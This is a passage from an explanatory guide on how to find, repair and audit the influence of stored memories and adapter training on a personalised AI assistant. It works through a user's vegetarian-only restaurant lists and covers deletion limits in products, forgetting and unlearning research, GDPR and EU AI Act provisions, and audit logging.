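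An engineer could estimate recollection for Mara by restarting from the adapter as it was just before the first rating, skipping the update and having a language model play her part. But simulated users can behave quite differently from real ones, and Li notes that small differences can grow over a conversation. Li also shows, in a simplified model of the loop, that random variation in a comparison can grow exponentially with the number of turns when the user and the assistant respond strongly to each other.

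A short simulation is therefore more dependable than one that covers a year. Rege describes a compromise that lets later interactions change for a limited number of rounds, then keeps the probabilities of what happens next as they were in the original history. The engineer could simulate the assistant's next ten answers to Mara this way, once with a user who dislikes all long answers and once with a user who disliked only the first. If the first rating matters in one simulation but not the other, its effect depends on whether Mara disliked long answers in general. The engineer can ask her, or look at how she rated the few long answers the assistant still wrote.

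## Correcting the cause and keeping a record others can check

Suppose the tests have identified causes for Mara's two complaints. The note "Mara is vegetarian" and the chat of 14 March can each produce the vegetarian-only lists, and the answers she shortened explain part of the brevity her adapter learned. She now wants both faults fixed, and an auditor wants evidence that the fix worked.

If Mara deletes only the note, a background process could reread the March chat and write the note again. The repair should therefore start at the source:

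1. Copy the note, the chat, the settings and the test results before changing anything.
2. Correct or delete the source, here the March chat.
3. Correct or delete everything derived from it, including merged notes and summaries. If the system kept the lineage, it lists them.
4. Retrain the adapter without the responsible records, or with Mara's cuts undone.
5. Repeat the original requests and score them by the original rule.

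A correction can be safer than a deletion. If the March chat has to be kept, a note such as "Mara's sister is vegetarian, but Mara eats everything" helps the model interpret it correctly. The drawback is that her sister's diet stays on file.

Mara's lists were vegetarian-only 18 times in 20 with her history and twice without it, so a complete repair should bring the count back to about 2, not 0. If the count is 3 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 5% to 36%. That rules out a rate near the old one, but the assistant could still be giving vegetarian-only lists a quarter of the time. Testing new requests would narrow the range and show whether the repair works only for the original twenty. Mara should also ask for recipes for her sister's next visit to check that the repair hasn't changed those, and repeat the test a few weeks later in case the note has come back.

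### Where deletion stops short

In ChatGPT, each of the obvious actions leaves something behind, according to OpenAI's help page:

| What Mara does | What remains |
|---|---|
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | The chat, file or email that the information came from |
| Deletes the March chat | Any saved memory made from it |
| Deletes the saved memory | Mentions in past chats, and possibly a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days |
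| Selects "Delete and turn off memory" | Past chats, which ChatGPT may use to build new memories if she turns the feature back on |
| Disconnects an app such as Gmail | Past chats that already used the app's content |

"Don't mention this again" is a poor fix for Mara's problem. OpenAI describes it as reducing future references to the information. The assistant could stop writing "since you're vegetarian", which was a clue to the fault, and still list only vegetarian restaurants. Mara would catch this with her restaurant count, but she might miss it if she only searched the answers for the word "vegetarian".

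Asking the assistant to forget something is also unreliable. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives examples from three products. A user asked ChatGPT to forget a fact, and it brought the fact up right afterward. Microsoft's Copilot removed a fact from its saved memories and promised not to retain it, but still referred to it because the fact remained in the chat. In Gemini, a user deleted the messages that mentioned Paris, but the remaining replies still revealed the location. These are single demonstrations, so they don't establish how often the failure happens.

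Ohrimenko proposes deleting every reply that the model wrote with the unwanted message in its context, then every reply written with one of those in context, and so on. For a message *m*, the set to delete is

Dep(*m*) = {*m*} ∪ Dep(*m*′) for every reply *m*′ that had *m* in its context

The repetition is necessary because information can remain in a conversation after the model can no longer read the message it came from. In one example, the model could read only the last five messages, but its eighth message still depended on the user's location, given in the first, because the fourth had carried it forward. In an ordinary chat, the rule would delete almost everything after the unwanted message. Ohrimenko's system therefore gives the model only the most relevant earlier messages, so fewer replies depend on any one of them.

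### How often deleted information comes back

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, built 50 synthetic conversation histories containing 135 requests to forget something. They made a copy of each history with small talk in place of the requests. A system got credit for forgetting a fact only if it could recall the fact from the copy, so a system with a bad memory couldn't pass by accident. They tested six memory systems, as well as models that read the whole history, and no combination passed more than 1.5% of the requests.

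The test was strict: to pass, a system had to answer every question about the request correctly, resist five kinds of attempt to extract the information, and still answer three questions about unrelated facts. The separate scores are more informative than the pass rate. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the model, Mem0 got credit for forgetting on 8.5% of the direct questions. LangMem reached 37.9% but scored 20.0% on the unrelated facts, partly because it remembered less to begin with. Several systems had no way to delete anything during a conversation, and some of them stored the request to forget as one more message.

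Requests to replace one fact with another, like Mara's, went better. With the two stronger models, every system scored at least 61.9% on giving the new value. But attempts to extract the old value usually succeeded. That would be serious for someone hiding a diagnosis, but it matters less for Mara, who mostly wants better restaurant recommendations. Xie and colleagues made their requests in conversation, so the results don't measure how well the delete buttons in commercial products work.

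A summary can preserve information the user deleted. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) stored an invented secret code in a model's memory, built a summary from the memory and deleted the original record. After deletion, one direct question recovered the code in 68% of 200 cases, and in none of the matching cases where the memory had never held it. When the researchers also removed the affected summaries and rebuilt them from the remaining records, recovery fell to zero. This is a best case because the summaries were word-for-word copies and the system had a complete record of their sources.

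Other messages can together reveal a fact that none of them states. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 456 secrets hidden in long conversations. For example, a contract might name a firm, a filing might name the firm's owner, and a dinner record might name the owner's spouse. The researchers deleted every message that stated a secret, along with everything derived from those messages. Models given the remaining evidence could still pick the right answer from four options 85% to 99% of the time. After the researchers deleted ten more messages chosen by a language model, the models were still right 39% to 76% of the time.

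The systems' own searches found much less of this evidence. In a store that retrieved single messages, deleting the direct statements lowered recovery of the secrets through the ordinary search from 91–95% to 57–60%, although the remaining evidence was still enough to infer nearly every secret. A system can therefore seem to have forgotten something when its search has only missed the evidence.

Mara's history might contain a similar trail, and the faulty note would have created much of it. A model could infer from months of vegetarian restaurant lists that she is vegetarian, even after she deletes the note and the March chat. An engineer should run the final test twice, once with ordinary retrieval and once with the remaining chats that most strongly suggest she is vegetarian placed in the context.

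### Removing a cause from an adapter

Deleting the whole adapter is the simplest remedy. In Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach's *Separable Expert Architecture* (2026), everything learned about a user is in one folder, which holds a small adapter and a few other files. Deleting the folder leaves the shared model untouched. To check the result, the researchers compared word frequencies in answers written without the folder, *p*, with those in saved unpersonalized answers, *q*, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

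*D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*w*) log( *p*(*w*) / *q*(*w*) )

The sum runs over the tokens *w*, and identical distributions give zero. A comparison passed if its divergence was at most about twice the usual difference between repeated unpersonalized runs. One model passed 82% of the comparisons and the other 89%.

The failures probably don't mean that anything personal remained, because both sets of answers came from a model without the user's files. The pass rate depends heavily on the limit. A limit equal to the usual difference would have given pass rates of 24% and 17%, and a limit three times as large would have given 97% and 99%. An engineer using this check should also run it with the adapter attached, to confirm that it fails when it should.

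Schneider and colleagues tested removing a user's whole folder rather than the effect of one interaction. Mara may not want to lose everything her adapter has learned just to remove the effect of ten edits. Retraining without those records is often quick enough to be practical for one user, as the training times above suggest. The new adapter will not have been trained on them, provided the engineer also removes them from other examples' prompts.

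*Unlearning* is meant to avoid retraining. It adjusts the existing weights until the model no longer shows the effect of certain data. *U-CAN* (2026), a method for recommendation models, divides the training data into a set to forget and a set to keep, then changes only the adapter. Someone still has to choose the set to forget, and *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) found that this choice determines both what a model can unlearn and what else the process damages. Sets chosen by retrieval didn't make models suppress only the target. If influence scores lead to the wrong ten records for Mara, unlearning could damage behavior she likes and leave the brevity in place.

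An unlearned model can also pass one test for forgetting and fail another. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) reports that Llama 3, after unlearning invented facts in English, passed the test in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed it in Hindi's own script. Compressing a model to make it cheaper to run can also bring knowledge back. In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026), unlearned models kept about 13% of the original model's knowledge on one benchmark, but about 54% after compression to four bits per weight. An engineer should therefore test the compressed version if that is what users get.

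### Who can run which check

| | Usual access | Checks within reach | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Settings, displayed sources, old chats, an export of her data | Answers with and without memory, before and after a deletion | Retrieval logs, backups and weights |
| Company | Logs, old versions of notes, weights, training records | All the removal and retraining tests, if it kept the records | Independent confirmation of its own findings |
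| Outside auditor | Whatever the company, a regulator or a court grants | From a user's tests to a full rerun, depending on access | Certainty that the company handed over everything |

An auditor with no special access can still test a product's deletion controls. Using Saleh and colleagues' paired design, the auditor opens two new accounts and holds the same conversations in both, but also gives the assistant an invented fact in one of them. The auditor deletes the fact, then asks the assistant questions in both accounts that would reveal it. Repeating this with many facts tests deletion in the product generally, though it can't establish what happened in Mara's account.

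In Mara's case, the auditor should ask for a frozen copy of her memory store, the retrieval logs, and a way to run the same model version. If the company provides only the logs, the auditor can confirm which notes the model read but can't run a removal test.

### What the law gives a user

Article 15 of the GDPR gives Mara the right to get a copy of her personal data and to find out why the company processes it and how long it plans to keep it. The company normally has a month to respond. Article 17 lets her have data erased "without undue delay" on certain grounds, such as when she withdraws the consent that the processing relied on. There are exceptions, including for data the company must keep by law or needs for a legal claim. Neither article expressly requires a company to work out which conversation caused a preference.

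Mara may have more success with Article 16, the right to have inaccurate data corrected. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026), an article from a US law firm, describes a mistake much like hers. A user with a gluten allergy asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, and the assistant concludes that the user is no longer allergic. The article treats this as an accuracy problem under the GDPR. It also notes that saved memories usually sit in identifiable, searchable storage, so access and deletion duties are easier to apply to them than to model weights.

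In case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that handing over an algorithm was not enough. It suggested that a company might meet this duty by explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to what a removal test measures. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must disclose the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

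The ruling concerns decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects. A list of restaurants almost certainly doesn't qualify, but a loan refusal based on a false note might.

The EU AI Act's logging duties don't apply yet. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organizations using the systems to keep those logs for at least six months. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponing these duties took effect on 27 July 2026. The law firm Garrigues gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Annex III doesn't list assistants that recommend restaurants. For high-risk systems, the Act requires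 logs that help identify risks and monitor operation, but it doesn't specifically require a record of which note affected which answer.

The UK's version of the GDPR has similar rights of access, correction and erasure. California's privacy law gives rights to know, correct and delete. Loomba and Leong point out that the California law treats inferences used to profile someone as personal information, so it could cover "Mara is vegetarian" even though she never said it. However, its right to delete applies to information a business collected *from* the consumer, so Mara might find it easier to have an inference corrected than deleted.

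### Keeping logs without keeping the data

A log that proves a note was in the context may contain the note itself. Keeping the log would then preserve the information that Mara wanted gone, but if the company deletes the log, nobody can check the finding later.

Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, gave Mem0 messages containing three secrets, then had it delete the matching memories. No active memory mentioned the secrets afterwards, but all three were still in its files because the delete function had written the old text into a history table. That table is useful to an auditor, but it keeps text that a user may have asked to erase.

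Their own design, Linera, encrypts each item and makes a note's key depend on the keys of everything the model read when it wrote the note:

key(note) = hash(keys of its sources, the note's own secret value)

When the user deletes a message, the software destroys the means of computing that message's key. This makes the message and every note and summary derived from it unreadable, even in backups, without the software having to find them. The record of which item came from which stays readable, so an auditor can still see that a message existed and how many notes came from it, but not what any of them contained.

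Ameur and colleagues tested this with 71 secrets planted in ten long conversations. After ordinary deletion, an attacker with all the files and current keys could recover information about 70 of the secrets. When each item was encrypted with an independent key, the attacker could still recover information about 67, because the model had copied them into other notes. With Linera, the attacker could recover none. Linera doesn't cover model weights or other messages in which the user repeated the secret.

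The cost is that Linera also erases notes that merely had the deleted message among their sources. If the model wrote each note from *f* messages and the user deletes a random share *p* of all messages, the share of notes lost is about

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*f*</sup>

Deleting 1% of messages therefore loses about 4% of notes when *f* is 4, and 63% when *f* is 100. In the tests, the loss was 3.8% when the model wrote notes from four messages at a time, and 73.0% when it used whole sessions and earlier summaries. In the second case, the score for answering questions about the remaining information fell from 27.8 to 13.8, and rebuilding the lost notes from the surviving messages raised it to 27.9.

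A smaller measure is to keep a fingerprint, a short code computed from the deleted text with a secret key. Saleh and colleagues used one to stop a system from saving a deleted fact again. It worked only for exact matches, so a fingerprint of "Mara is vegetarian" would not block "Mara doesn't eat meat". An audit log could also store a fingerprint instead of the note. If Mara kept her own copy of the note, the company could later confirm that it matches the log entry. The company should store the key separately from the fingerprints, since anyone with both could guess a predictable sentence like "Mara is vegetarian" and check the guess.

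Under Article 18 of the GDPR, Mara can also ask a company to keep her data but largely stop using it while the company checks its accuracy, or when she needs the data for a legal claim. This would preserve the evidence without letting the note influence more dinners. Whichever method they choose, the engineer should finish the removal tests before making the text unreadable, because nobody can rerun them afterwards.

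### What to put in the audit record

Someone else should be able to repeat the work without asking the person who did it any questions. Xie and colleagues saved the model, the judge and the configuration for each run and fixed the random seeds used to build their data, so a reader can trace each reported number to its set-up.

The record should also include the raw answers, because someone with only the scores could wrongly conclude that deletion had worked. In one of Saleh and colleagues' experiments, Mistral and Phi-3 scored zero for revealing the secrets, although the secret was in 77 of Mistral's 104 raw answers and 78 of Phi-3's. The scoring program missed them because the requested answer format didn't match the one it read.

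For Mara's restaurants, the record might look like this, with invented details:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Her history makes vegetarian-only restaurant lists more common |
| Requests and scoring | The exact text of all twenty requests; the score is 1 only if every restaurant is vegetarian; the scorer didn't know which answers used memory |
| System | App, plan, settings, model version, search index, dates and any random seeds |
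| Memory | A copy of the store before the tests, or fingerprints of its items |
| Original effect | 18 of 20 with her history, 2 of 20 without |
| Removal tests | Each item removed, whether from the context or the store, what replaced it, and the results for irrelevant notes |
| Raw results | Every answer and score, including failed and discarded runs |
| Origin of the note | Two messages from 14 March, and whether the link was recorded at the time or reconstructed |
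| Repair | What Mara or the engineer corrected, deleted or retrained, when, and what they left in place |
| Retest | 3 of 20 on 2 December 2026, with an interval of 5% to 36%; a second test due in January |
| Remaining doubts | Possible effects of old restaurant lists; no access to backups |
| Storage | Who can read the record, and when its personal contents will be deleted |

The retest entry should list the ways of asking that the test covered, as Lizzo and Heck recommend for claims about forgetting. Mara's retest covered restaurant requests in English, in new chats. It didn't cover recipes, other languages or search queries that the assistant writes.

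The record should also show which steps a reviewer can repeat and which they can only inspect. If the company has retired the model version, the reviewer can still rescore the saved answers and check the arithmetic, but a new run would test a different assistant.
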